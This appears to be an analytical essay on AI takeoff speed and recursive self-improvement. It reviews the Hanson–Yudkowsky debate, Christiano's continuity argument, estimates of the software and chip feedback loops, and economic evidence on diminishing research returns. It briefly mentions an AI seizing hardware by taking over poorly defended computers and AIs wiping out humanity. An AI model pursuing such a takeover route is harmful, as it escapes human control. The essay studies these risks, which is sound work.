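# Do the arguments against a fast AI takeoff hold when AI rewrites its own learning algorithms?

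## The dispute and the terms it uses

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about how long that period would last and whether the whole world would go through it together. A *fast* takeoff is too quick for society to adjust to. In a *local* takeoff, a single project comes to exceed the rest of the world combined. Much of the disagreement is about what happens once AI systems do AI research, and in particular once they improve their learning algorithms.

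### Good's argument and the step it leaves out

The British statistician I. J. Good started the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, it could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind. He expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but declined to guess how its successors would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

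Good wrote "unquestionably," but he did not prove that each machine could improve on itself by as large a margin as the one before. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, described the process as a sequence of systems, each created by the previous one and more intelligent than its creator by at least some fixed margin, δ. A long enough sequence reaches superintelligence, but the sequence continues only if every gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis.

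It could fail in several ways. Intelligence may have a ceiling, or more intelligent systems may not be much better designers. Returns may also diminish. In Chalmers's example, a 10 per cent increase in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent increase in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine in that series is more intelligent than its maker, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

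Chalmers pointed out that the thesis need only hold for a limited number of steps (he suggested a hundred) if that many increments of δ are enough for superintelligence. A sceptic therefore has to argue that returns fade early, not just that they fade eventually, which almost everyone accepts. Chalmers also admitted that an argument that works on one scale of intelligence will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. This is partly why later economic work often measures the efficiency of AI systems instead of their intelligence.

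### The 2008 debate

In late 2008 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated on the blog Overcoming Bias whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, or "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. Yudkowsky argued that an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms should "either flatline or FOOM", meaning that the improvements would either soon stop producing further improvements or cascade at a rate unrelated to human progress. He thought a gradual path between the two would need an improbably exact law of diminishing returns. He also expected the cascade to be local, because it would run inside a system that can modify itself, and human brains cannot be modified in that way. Hanson found this picture extreme, and in one comment described it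 as a "week-old box" that orders a few proteins by mail and uses them to build an industry "more powerful than the entire rest of the world".

The two debated live at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and Hanson returned to the subject in 2014, according to a short history on the forum LessWrong. Hanson had expected emulations of human brains to arrive before other kinds of AI, which looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano then took up the case for a gradual takeoff, revisiting Hanson's arguments in a 2018 post and adding new ones. Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

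Part of the dispute is over what "fast" means. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used it for a transition lasting minutes, hours or days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), think that speed very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a new model takes about three months. They say a takeoff would take months even under aggressive assumptions. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff* calls a takeoff soft if it takes years or decades. A twelve-month takeoff would be much too slow to count as fast by Bostrom's definition, but few governments could pass and enforce a law in that time.

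### Three questions that people run together

The dispute is about whether AI takes part in its own improvement, whether progress then accelerates, and whether one project gets ahead of everyone else. A yes to one of these questions does not settle the others.

The answer to the first question has been yes for some years. The philosopher Toby Ord gives examples in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026): in 2016 researchers used AI to find better ways of adjusting neural networks during training, in 2022 others used it to find faster methods of multiplying matrices, and AI now helps to write the code for new AI systems. These all count as recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, in which AI helps to make more capable AI, which then contributes more. Usage varies. Yudkowsky's 2008 definition covered only an AI that rewrites its own cognitive algorithms. Cunningham, Althoff and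 colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that some writers would apply the term to almost any technology that has contributed to its own improvement, while others reserve it for one that has fully automated that improvement. Ord includes cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The broad sense has the advantage of leaving the second question open.

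That second question is about what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. AI can take part in its own improvement without producing such acceleration. Yudkowsky's own example was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form machines can run. A compiler that optimises itself runs perhaps 50 per cent faster after one rewrite and never improves again. In an intermediate case, if AI replaced human researchers and worked ten times as quickly, progress would jump to a higher speed and might then stay there. Davidson and colleagues are willing to call that an intelligence explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Two authors can therefore expect the same future but disagree about whether an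 "explosion" is likely.

On the third question, several firms might share the acceleration. If ten firms copied each other's discoveries within weeks, AI could advance very fast without any firm getting far ahead. Yudkowsky himself separated the two issues, and his later technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, has a section on local versus distributed explosions. The questions still interact because, as Ord observes, a rival a few months behind has a much larger capability gap to close when progress is fast.

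### What a learning algorithm is

A learning algorithm is the procedure that turns data and computation into a trained model. For a large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, the algorithm includes the architecture (how the units of an artificial neural network connect), the objective (at first, usually, to predict the next piece of a text) and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the network's numbers, or weights, after each error). The data are texts, and chips do the computation. The trained model is essentially a large file of weights, which a company can run for customers or use for research. A better algorithm can produce a better model from the same texts and chips, or an equally good model with less data or computation.

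An AI that "improves itself" might therefore be doing any of several things. Ord lists, among others, an AI that fine-tunes its own weights, one that modifies its harness (the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools and instructions), and one that makes the next model cheaper to train or more capable. Modifying the harness doesn't change the learning algorithm, but work on the training process can, which then benefits every later model that developers train in the new way.

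Economists measure this kind of progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability. If a result that once took 100 units of computation now takes 10, efficiency has risen tenfold. Cunningham and colleagues give a simple version based on GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The training time needed to match its accuracy at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year on average. They add that a fuller measure would cover what models can do with their training and account for improvements whose benefit depends on the size of the training run.

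Effective compute is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Doubling the number of chips doubles effective compute, and so does halving the computation needed for a given result. Using Epoch AI's figures, Davidson and colleagues estimated that physical computation was growing 4.2-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing somewhat more than tenfold. They also estimated that a thousandfold rise in effective compute has produced an improvement as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

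Algorithmic efficiency is easy to measure, but it isn't the same as intelligence. Better algorithms let a developer run more copies of an AI researcher on the same chips. Ord points out that models based on efficiency therefore describe an explosion of labour, in which the number of workers grows but their quality stays the same. He regards these models as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on making its successors cleverer. Cunningham and colleagues warn that efficiency could also overstate progress, because if model capabilities had a hard ceiling, efficiency could keep accelerating while capabilities did not.

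### Three feedback loops

AI could improve AI through three loops. The fastest is the software feedback loop, in which AI produces better AI by improving algorithms (including learning algorithms), data and other software, with the stock of chips held fixed. In the chip technology loop, AI designs better chips. In the chip production loop, AI and robots build more chips. The table gives Davidson and colleagues' estimates. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so six orders of magnitude are a factor of a million.

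| Loop | Work that AI takes over | Typical delay | Room for growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research and engineering at AI developers | About 3 months to train a leading model; much less for improvements made after training | About 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Research and design at firms such as NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML | Months to bring new technology into factories; perhaps a year to print as many chips as already exist | About 6 orders of magnitude, of which 2 lie within the current kind of chip |
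| Chip production | All labour in building and running chip factories, mining included | Years to build a factory | About 5 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth; about 9 more with all the energy of the sun |

The software limit is the least certain of these figures. Davidson and colleagues suppose that the first AI to match the best humans will take 10<sup>29</sup> operations to train, against about 10<sup>24</sup> for a human's lifetime of learning. Matching the brain's efficiency would then gain five orders of magnitude, and they estimate that another seven may be possible beyond that, with very wide uncertainty. The total is 12 in the body of the essay but 13 in its summary. The chip technology figure is better grounded because it extends to Landauer's limit, a physical bound on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation.

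The same authors derive three types of intelligence explosion from these loops. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an "AI-technology" explosion needs the software and chip technology loops, and a "full-stack" explosion needs all three. They come in this order because software is entirely virtual and AI developers have direct access to their own workflows, while chip production would require advanced robotics. The authors put the chance that progress would accelerate after full automation at about 50 per cent for the software loop alone, 75 per cent for the first two loops together and 90 per cent for all three. These estimates, which they call very rough, leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

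A weak software loop would delay an explosion and probably make it more gradual, but would not rule it out. Davidson and colleagues think it fairly plausible that software and chip design together will be too weak to accelerate, and that AI progress will speed up only slowly as factories multiply. They find it about as plausible that a rapid burst of software progress will stall after some three orders of magnitude, with the slower loops driving progress later. The type of explosion also affects who would control it. An explosion driven by software alone would favour whoever already owns the most chips and the best algorithms, possibly a single company. The slower loops depend on chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and eventually on a much wider industrial base.

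The usual equations treat improvement as continuous, which leaves out another reason that delays matter. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985 that if AI took over the work of doubling computer speeds, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year and the next six months, so that speed would become infinite by the end of the fourth year. Ord shows that this result requires the time for each round of improvement, which he calls the generation time, to shrink towards zero quickly enough. If a round can never take less than some fixed time, say a month, capability stays finite at every date, however large the gain from each round. Growth could still outpace any exponential, so a minimum training time rules out a mathematical singularity but not a fast takeoff.

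### The objections

Some objections to a fast takeoff come from economics. One is that research has diminishing returns. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort, and Cunningham and colleagues start from this pattern. Another is that research needs several inputs at once, including human judgement, data and computation for experiments. When one of these is scarce, more of the others may help little.

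The other family of arguments, which goes back to Hanson, concerns locality. He holds that most tools need thousands of small insights to become effective, and that these usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Competitors also learn from and copy one another, so an innovator's lead tends to stay modest.

Yudkowsky replies to both that the evidence comes from a period when the human brains doing the research stayed roughly the same while everything around them improved.

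## Why rewriting the learning algorithm is said to be different

Yudkowsky made his case in a series of blog posts between June and December 2008. He accepted the historical record as a guide to some future inventions. For example, he could well believe that the world economy would start to double every seven years or so if the next big invention were a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. But he thought an AI that redesigns its own thinking was a different case, and the dispute since then has largely been about whether he was right about that.

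### The level that stayed fixed

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a post that Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected, Yudkowsky sorts the causes behind any solved problem into five levels. If the solution is a bridge, the object level is the bridge itself. The knowledge behind it, such as how gravity works, is the second level. The third is what he calls metaknowledge, or knowledge of how to find things out, with science and mathematics as his main examples. The fourth, the cognitive level, is the neural circuitry that does the thinking, which nobody can observe from the inside. The fifth, the metacognitive level, is whatever built that circuitry, which for humans is natural selection.

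Influence has run almost entirely one way through these levels. Natural selection built brains over hundreds of millions of years, and brains then built science, engineering and bridges in a few thousand. There was some feedback. Farming, for example, supported far more people and freed some of them to specialise, but no tool or theory rebuilt the brain. Brains rewire with practice, but the procedure by which they rewire stayed the same, and that procedure is the nearest thing humans have to a learning algorithm. Yudkowsky's example is Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. The person who invented it did not become a Bayesian reasoner, because he could not install the theorem in his own head.

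Evolution shows much the same pattern. Natural selection acts on genes, but genetic changes have rarely altered how selection itself works. Sex is the clearest exception, because it added recombination to the older cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. In "Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion", Yudkowsky points out that biologists organize the history of life around these few exceptions. He takes this as a sign that changes to the process of improvement itself are rare and powerful.

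Writing a chess program is an object-level task for a capable AI. Writing a better algorithm than X for storing and retrieving memories is also an object-level task, but if the AI's own memory uses X, the AI can adopt the replacement. It will then have a better memory for everything it does, including designing the next algorithm. The first and last of the five levels have then become the same thing, and Yudkowsky reserved the word "recursion" for this.

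Language models only partly fit his picture of an AI that edits its own source code in working memory. A better learning algorithm for a language model takes effect only when somebody trains a new model with it, which takes months for a leading model. The self-improvement loop still exists, but it runs through a succession of models, and each round requires time and chips.

Yudkowsky's evidence that the cognitive level matters so much comes mostly from comparing humans with chimpanzees. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, and building it does not seem to take a thousand times as many genes, yet the two species differ enormously in what they can make. Progress also did not slow down as brains improved. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step before it. He concluded that evolution met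 no diminishing returns in its search for better brain designs, at least up to the human level, although it was a blind process working at a roughly constant rate.

That inference is weaker than it looks, and Yudkowsky later refined part of it. In *New report*, the post announcing his technical report, he suggests reading the growth of hominid brains as evidence that extra brain size brought increasing returns in *fitness*, presumably because the brain's wiring had improved. He warns against treating it as direct evidence of how intelligence scales with brain size. Concluding anything about how hard it will be for engineers or AI systems to improve a learning algorithm requires a further inference.

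The five levels correctly distinguish inventing science from rewriting one's own neural circuitry. Yudkowsky was right that people have to separate the two before they can argue about whether their effects would be similar, but the levels don't show how fast the rewriting would go.

### Engelbart and the bond

Hanson opened the November 2008 debate with an imaginary firm, UberTool, which has found a set of tools that help improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself, use each round of tools to build the next, and emerge once it can dominate most industries. Hanson then described the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a real person who had come close to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of building better computer tools. His team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to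 a thousand computer professionals in 1968. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team dispersed. Hanson asked why AI that improves itself should take off when Engelbart's project did not.

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive", Yudkowsky answers that Engelbart's loop contained too little of the work. Suppose Engelbart overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the work of writing is fighting the typewriter. A word processor that he expected to make people 20 per cent more productive would then make them only 2 per cent more productive, because the hard part, coming up with good sentences and arguments, happens in the brain, which a word processor doesn't change. His team also depended on the outside world for nearly all of its progress. If a group creates 1 per cent of the technology it uses, a 50 per cent boost to its own work speeds up its overall progress by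 only half a per cent. Even if a 50 per cent boost leads to a further 10 per cent and then 1 per cent, the total gain is about two-thirds, far too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains.

This explains well why Engelbart failed, but it also sets a demanding condition for AI. A self-improvement loop gets stronger only in proportion to the share of the whole process it includes. An AI that writes all of a laboratory's code but still waits for human decisions, chips from outside suppliers and months of experiments is in a better position than Engelbart was, but how much better is an empirical question.

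Yudkowsky (2008), in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, tried to state the condition exactly with a parable about money. A man earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. He then buys a single $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the $500 too. His total earnings after *t* years are 100,500*t* instead of 100,000*t*, so they still grow linearly, only slightly faster. Suppose instead that he starts with $100,000 in bonds paying 5 per cent interest and reinvests 80 per cent of the interest. His holding then grows in proportion to e<sup>0.04*t*</sup> and doubles about every 17 years. Because he reinvests, each gain raises his earning rate further, indefinitely, whereas the single bond raised it only once.

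The first process is *y* = *mt*, where *y* is the total so far and *m* is a constant. The second is d*y*/d*t* = *my*, so the rate of gain depends on the total. Yudkowsky generalised this to describe recursion by replacing an existing curve *y* = *f*(*t*) with d*y*/d*t* = *f*(*y*).

The parable also suggests a way to test any supposed feedback loop, which is to increase the output and see how much faster the process runs afterwards. Suppose the man unexpectedly receives $10,000. If he puts half of any windfall into bonds, his later earnings rise permanently. If he buys $100 of bonds a year whatever happens, his later earnings barely change.

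### Engineers who run on their own chips

In the same post, Yudkowsky applied this test to Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, which he put at every 18 months. Chip engineers already use computers to design computers. To judge whether this is a strong loop, he imagined giving Intel's engineers either nothing newer than 1998 computers or sealed computers from 2018. He guessed that the doubling time would change from 18 months to something like 17 or 19, but he did not work at Intel and was open to correction. One commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip design on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that a cluster of old machines could do it at negligible cost to Intel, but he allowed that simulating the physics of new chip technologies might be an exception.

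He then changed one assumption and supposed that the engineers are themselves software, human minds that run on the chips they design, and that the rest of the economy runs on those chips too, with robots that speed up at the same rate. When the chips become twice as fast, the engineers think twice as fast.

The mathematics takes only a few lines. Let *s* be the speed of the chips, which in ordinary history grows exponentially with calendar time, so that *s* = e<sup>*t*</sup> in suitable units. Now suppose that what really drives progress is the amount of thinking time that engineers have put in. Call that *y*. For human engineers the two hypotheses fit past data equally well, because their thinking time passes at the same rate as the calendar. For engineers who run on chips they come apart. Speed is now *s* = e<sup>*y*</sup>, and thinking time accumulates at the speed of the chips:

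d*y*/d*t* = e<sup>*y*</sup>

The solution is *y* = −ln(*C* − *t*), where the constant *C* depends on the starting point. The speed of the chips is then 1/(*C* − *t*), which goes to infinity as *t* approaches the date *C*.

The first doubling takes 18 months. The second also takes 18 months of thinking time, but only nine calendar months. The third takes four and a half calendar months, and so on. If the engineers move to faster chips only when each doubling is complete, the total is 36 months. If they upgrade continuously, the total is about 26 months. This is Solomonoff's shrinking series with a mechanism added, since the engineers think faster on faster chips.

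Yudkowsky did not expect infinite speed, since physics rules it out, and he used an example to show how a stall would play out in the model. Suppose chip progress would have halted from 2020 to 2030 in a world of ordinary humans. Engineers whose minds run on chips would face the same obstacle and would also need ten years of thought to get past it. But if they were running 256 times as fast by then (eight doublings), those ten years would take about two weeks of calendar time.

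The new loop also passes the windfall test. If these engineers were given chips from six doublings ahead, without any of the knowledge behind them, their progress as seen from outside would become 64 times as fast, while human engineers given the same chips would save perhaps a month.

Yudkowsky called the scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic". He also thought it left out the interesting part, because its engineers get faster but not smarter, and a chimpanzee cannot do in a hundred years what a human does in 95. Hanson objected in the comments that the model omits "the usual items in even the simplest standard growth models". He added that some loops of mutually reinforcing factors do not accelerate, so "recursive" cannot mean both the loop and the acceleration.

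Hanson's objection is fair. The explosion follows from two assumptions: that only thinking time limits research, and that constant thinking produces exponential improvement. If the exponential is replaced with a square root, so that *s* = √*y*, the same substitution makes speed rise linearly with calendar time. Progress then continues without exploding, even though the loop is just as closed. Moore's Law is also a doubtful source for the exponential, because it depended on ever-growing effort rather than a constant number of engineers. The economists' case begins with that growing effort. The example does show that using a tool is very different from running on it, and that a long record of using tools may provide no evidence about running on them.

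### Die out or run away

Yudkowsky drew a stronger conclusion from the same reasoning. Progress has passed through a chain of processes, from brains to metaknowledge to knowledge to tools, each with its own rate and its own sudden jumps. Once the end of such a chain fed back into its beginning, he expected progress either to fizzle or to accelerate explosively, with only an "extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" for gradual growth.

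Yudkowsky's examples of fizzling are the self-optimising compiler and EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to revise its own rules of thumb. EURISKO made a few useful changes to itself and then ran out of them. Yudkowsky argues that such programs fizzle because they have far less design ability than the humans who wrote them. He expected a sharp change once an AI could do AI theory well enough to rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code.

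He compared this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, where each neutron triggers the release of others. If each neutron releases 0.9994 others on average, the reaction dies away, and if it releases 1.0006, the reaction grows. A tiny, continuous change in the material separates the two outcomes. But how abrupt this looks from outside depends on how long each generation lasts. At 1.0006 per generation, a quantity takes about 1,150 generations to double. That can be a very short time for neutrons, but it is nearly three centuries if each generation means training a new model for three months. An AI loop that just passes the threshold would therefore grow slowly. It would grow explosively only if each generation kept raising the multiplier well above one or if the generations became much shorter.

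The keyhole is also wider than it sounds. In "Hard Takeoff", Yudkowsky counts an AI as having flatlined if it will need another fifty years to carry out the improvements it already has in mind. He usually spoke of a fast takeoff as taking hours or weeks, but in "What I Think, If Not Why" he wrote that his argument would still hold if it took two years. The range he considered improbable therefore runs from about two years to about fifty. That includes most of what other people mean by a gradual takeoff, so the claim still matters, but it isn't obvious that landing in a range this wide would take a coincidence.

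Yudkowsky did not derive the improbability from the equations. He did not think anyone could solve them for a real self-improving AI, and he said that discrete jumps and bottlenecks would make any quantitative forecast fail. He also named two loopholes, both of which he regarded as small. All the curves might change shape just beyond the known range, or intelligent design might run into diminishing returns where blind evolution had not. The second, however, is close to what the economists claim to have measured across many industries, and one can calculate whether the numbers allow a middle path.

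He did commit himself on some outcomes. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he allowed that programmers might use huge amounts of hardware to push an AI that cannot improve itself fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He thought this unlikely and said it would count against him to some degree. He ruled out the same AI then continuing smoothly past the level of a very smart human without gaining insight into its own workings and undergoing an intelligence explosion. Large language models have so far looked more like the case he considered unlikely, since most of their improvement has come from humans using very large amounts of hardware, but the outcome he ruled out concerns what happens next.

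### Hanson's reply from economic history

Hanson accepted that feedback loops matter, but argued in his discussion of UberTool that they are everywhere. Some tools help improve each other, and occasionally a set of them improves very quickly together. These "storms" usually run out. He wrote that no more than three in human history had an impact large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. Economies have always found better ways to improve, so even a tight feedback loop is weak evidence of a takeoff.

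In "Eliezer's Meta-level Determinism", Hanson then treated Yudkowsky's levels as a theory and tested it against the historical record. If changes to the optimising process matter most, the arrival of human culture should have produced one of the largest jumps in growth on record, and cells, sex, writing and science should have produced the next largest. Of five dramatic events in the early fossil record, perhaps two are changes of the kind predicted to be next largest, and none is of the kind predicted to be largest. The more recent arrivals of humans, farming and industry raised growth by broadly similar factors, although only the arrival of humans involved a new kind of brain. Writing appeared at about the same time as farming but probably did not cause it, because few people could write and what they wrote did not help anyone to farm.

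Yudkowsky replied that he had never meant the levels to predict growth rates, which he said measure the wrong thing. For example, a new kind of wolf might burn 10 per cent more energy and hunt 20 per cent better. If the supply of prey is fixed, it will replace the old kind, and there will be fewer wolves even though the design has improved. He also argued that changes to the optimising process are rare, so most of the historical record consists of ordinary innovations that opened the way to others.

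That defence is open to Hanson's question of why anyone should worry about a future change at the deepest level if past ones left no clear mark on growth. In "Test Near, Apply Far" he argued that because people can invent new abstractions without limit, an abstraction should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone relies on it for remote ones. Yudkowsky asked how an observer with only well-tested ideas could have foreseen, before human intelligence existed, what it would do. Hanson conceded that such an observer might well have lacked the evidence to predict this decently.

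Both were partly right. A rule that would have failed to predict the arrival of humans is a poor guide to the arrival of something comparable. Economic history therefore cannot refute Yudkowsky's particular abstraction, but that doesn't make the abstraction correct. Three transitions, whose causes historians still dispute, are too few to settle whether a fourth must resemble them.

### Hanson's history allows very fast growth

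Hanson does think that growth could become much faster. His article "Economics of the Singularity" (*IEEE Spectrum*, June 2008) describes history as a sequence of growth modes. The human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, about every 900 years when they farmed, and about every 15 years in the industrial era. Each change of mode made growth at least 60 times faster. Another change of that size would shorten the doubling time to months or weeks, and Hanson thought machine intelligence was the most likely cause.

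Yudkowsky took Hanson's forecast to mean that the economy would double every month, or grow about 4,000-fold in a year. That is a fast takeoff by any ordinary standard, and no government could keep pace with it. Hanson's scenario differs from Yudkowsky's in where the growth happens. In Yudkowsky's summary of Hanson's view, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, no single system could do all the work, and the gains flow through a worldwide network of suppliers and customers.

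Yudkowsky objected that the forecast didn't depend on what the next invention was. It gave the same doubling time for a superintelligence as for drugs that add five IQ points, which he thought was too slow for a superintelligence and too fast for the drugs. Hanson answered that his estimate was unconditional. He agreed that different inventions would bring different rates, but he did not know which would come next or what rate each would bring. Using a historical average this way is reasonable when one knows nothing more. Good evidence about how AI research responds to better AI would be a better basis for a forecast, but in 2008 neither of them had any.

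### Christiano's argument from continuity

Paul Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds" (2018) makes a different objection. Before there is an AI that is excellent at improving itself, there will be one that is mediocre at it, and before that, one that is bad at it but still slightly useful. Developers have good reason to use each of these as soon as it is worth using, so AI should begin to speed up AI research well before any system can do the job alone. By the time an excellent system arrives, the world will already be changing quickly, and the new system will have less of a lead over earlier ones.

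Christiano was arguing against Yudkowsky's picture of a threshold, in which a system is too weak to improve itself until it understands AI theory, and then takes over the whole process. Christiano expected no period in which AI was too weak to help improve itself. He also thought "slow" was a misleading name for his view, because AI would transform the economy *earlier* in a gradual takeoff than in a sudden one, with weaker systems contributing to the change.

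He proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, several times faster than any recorded growth of the world economy. In a fast takeoff, the economy would double within a single year before any four-year doubling was complete.

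The argument is strong against a sudden jump but much weaker against a short takeoff, because a curve can be continuous and still very steep. In the chip engineers model, for example, no step is larger than the ones around it and mediocre speed always comes before excellent speed, yet the whole process takes only about two to three years. Even a finite-time explosion can count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test. An economy that doubles in four years, then two, then one, with each doubling taking half as long as the last, would meet the test and still reach infinite size four years after the first doubling ends. Conversely, a change as broad as the one in Hanson's forecast could count as fast if growth moved from one mode to the next abruptly enough. The test measures how much economic warning people get, not how steep the curve becomes afterwards or whose growth it describes.

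Christiano's premise could also fail. He assumes that usefulness rises fairly smoothly as AI systems improve, and that developers deploy the weaker ones. Research might contain steps where automating 90 per cent of the work is worth little because humans still have to do the rest. If so, partial automation would bring modest gains, and removing the last human step would bring a large one. Finding out whether research has such bottlenecks requires data from laboratories.

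### The 2021 exchange

In September 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky began a long online debate on the matter, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's employer, published that November. One disagreement was about whether AI's effects would show up in economic output in time. Yudkowsky thought that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most industries until a system appeared that didn't need anyone's permission, so world output might never double in four years before then. Christiano expected people to find profitable uses for weaker systems despite the obstacles. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that economic output will probably work as a measure even after AIs have wiped out humanity, provided that someone can put a dollar value on what the AIs make for their own purposes.

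Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for an event other than the end of the world to which their views assigned different odds. This was hard because both expected AI to improve a great deal, and most near-term news would fit either view. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano gave an 8 per cent chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16 per cent. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores.

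By their own numbers, this favours Yudkowsky by a factor of about two, which is modest evidence. It bears on how quickly capabilities can arrive, but has almost no bearing on recursive self-improvement, since humans built the systems concerned, and a surprise of this kind fits a steep but smooth trend as well as a threshold.

### How much rests on recursion

By the time of that exchange, some researchers thought recursive self-improvement had received too much attention. Richard Ngo made this point to Yudkowsky in another of the 2021 conversations. Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, answered in "Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?" (2022). He explained that in the early 2010s people commonly told MIRI that machines with general intelligence were impossible, or that they would never exceed humans by much. The argument from recursive self-improvement was a reply to the second claim.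 If an AI can do what AI researchers do, it can work on better AI, so there is no reason for progress to stop at the human level. Soares did not think the danger depended on recursive self-improvement.

The 2008 posts support him in part. "Hard Takeoff" states that recursion is far from the only reason to expect a sudden rise. Yudkowsky also mentions the gap between chimpanzees and humans, which opened without brains rewriting brains, and the possibility that an AI suddenly gains far more hardware, for instance by taking over poorly defended computers on the internet. Showing that the software loop dies out would not refute either of these.

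But the same post calls recursion the "sharpest break with the past" among the reasons for a hard takeoff, so it is much more than a rebuttal to people who expected AI to stop at the human level. It was also his main reason for setting the economists' regularities aside, and the other two reasons can't replace it in that argument. More hardware is an ordinary input, which economists have well-developed ways of analyzing. In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argued that evolution had never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so a small change in what it selected for could bring a huge gain in those abilities. AI developers select for useful abilities at every stage, so they should see fewer such surprises. If Christiano is right, the case for treating AI research as an exception to diminishing returns depends on how much each improvement in the algorithms adds to the next.

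## Diminishing returns when AI does the research

Economists have a standard equation for how past improvements affect the next one. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe the growth of whole economies, and researchers have since applied it to computer chips, farming, medicine and software. For AI, let *A* be algorithmic efficiency and *R* the research effort that goes into raising it. The rate of improvement is then

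d*A*/d*t* = *θA*<sup>1−*β*</sup>*R*<sup>*λ*</sup>

where *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. If it is 1, twice the effort brings twice the progress. It is usually lower, because people duplicate each other's work and some tasks can't be split. The exponent *β* describes how much harder improvement gets as *A* rises. With *β* at zero, a team of fixed size would raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. With *β* at 1, the team would add the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage.

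The ratio *r* = *λ*/*β* is the return to research, or roughly the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. For example, if *λ* is 1 and *A* starts from a low level, *A*<sup>*β*</sup> grows in proportion to all the research done so far. If *β* is 2, doubling that total multiplies *A* by the square root of 2, which is half a doubling, so *r* is 0.5. When efficiency and effort both grow at steady rates, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort, a shortcut that many estimates use.

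### Ideas getting harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) tested whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. They divided the growth rate in each field by the number of researchers and called the result research productivity. The density of computer chips grew by about 35 per cent a year for nearly half a century, but by the end each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity fell by about 6.8 per cent a year. It fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease.

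Bloom and colleagues also looked at the whole United States economy, because new technologies might keep replacing those that stop improving. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, while the growth rate of total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, had fallen modestly. Research productivity had therefore fallen 41-fold.

Progress continued anyway because firms kept hiring researchers. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity fell so quickly in semiconductors because research effort rose so quickly, which used up the easier ideas sooner. A sudden surge in the number of AIs doing research could also use up the easier ideas in AI sooner.

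The figures don't establish that the extra researchers caused the growth. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) reexamines the data for the whole American economy. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year from 1948 to 2014 and research effort by 5.15 per cent, which gives an *r* of 0.27, compared with about 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' central estimate. When Erdil and colleagues fitted a version of the equation that allows for random shocks, they got about 0.25.

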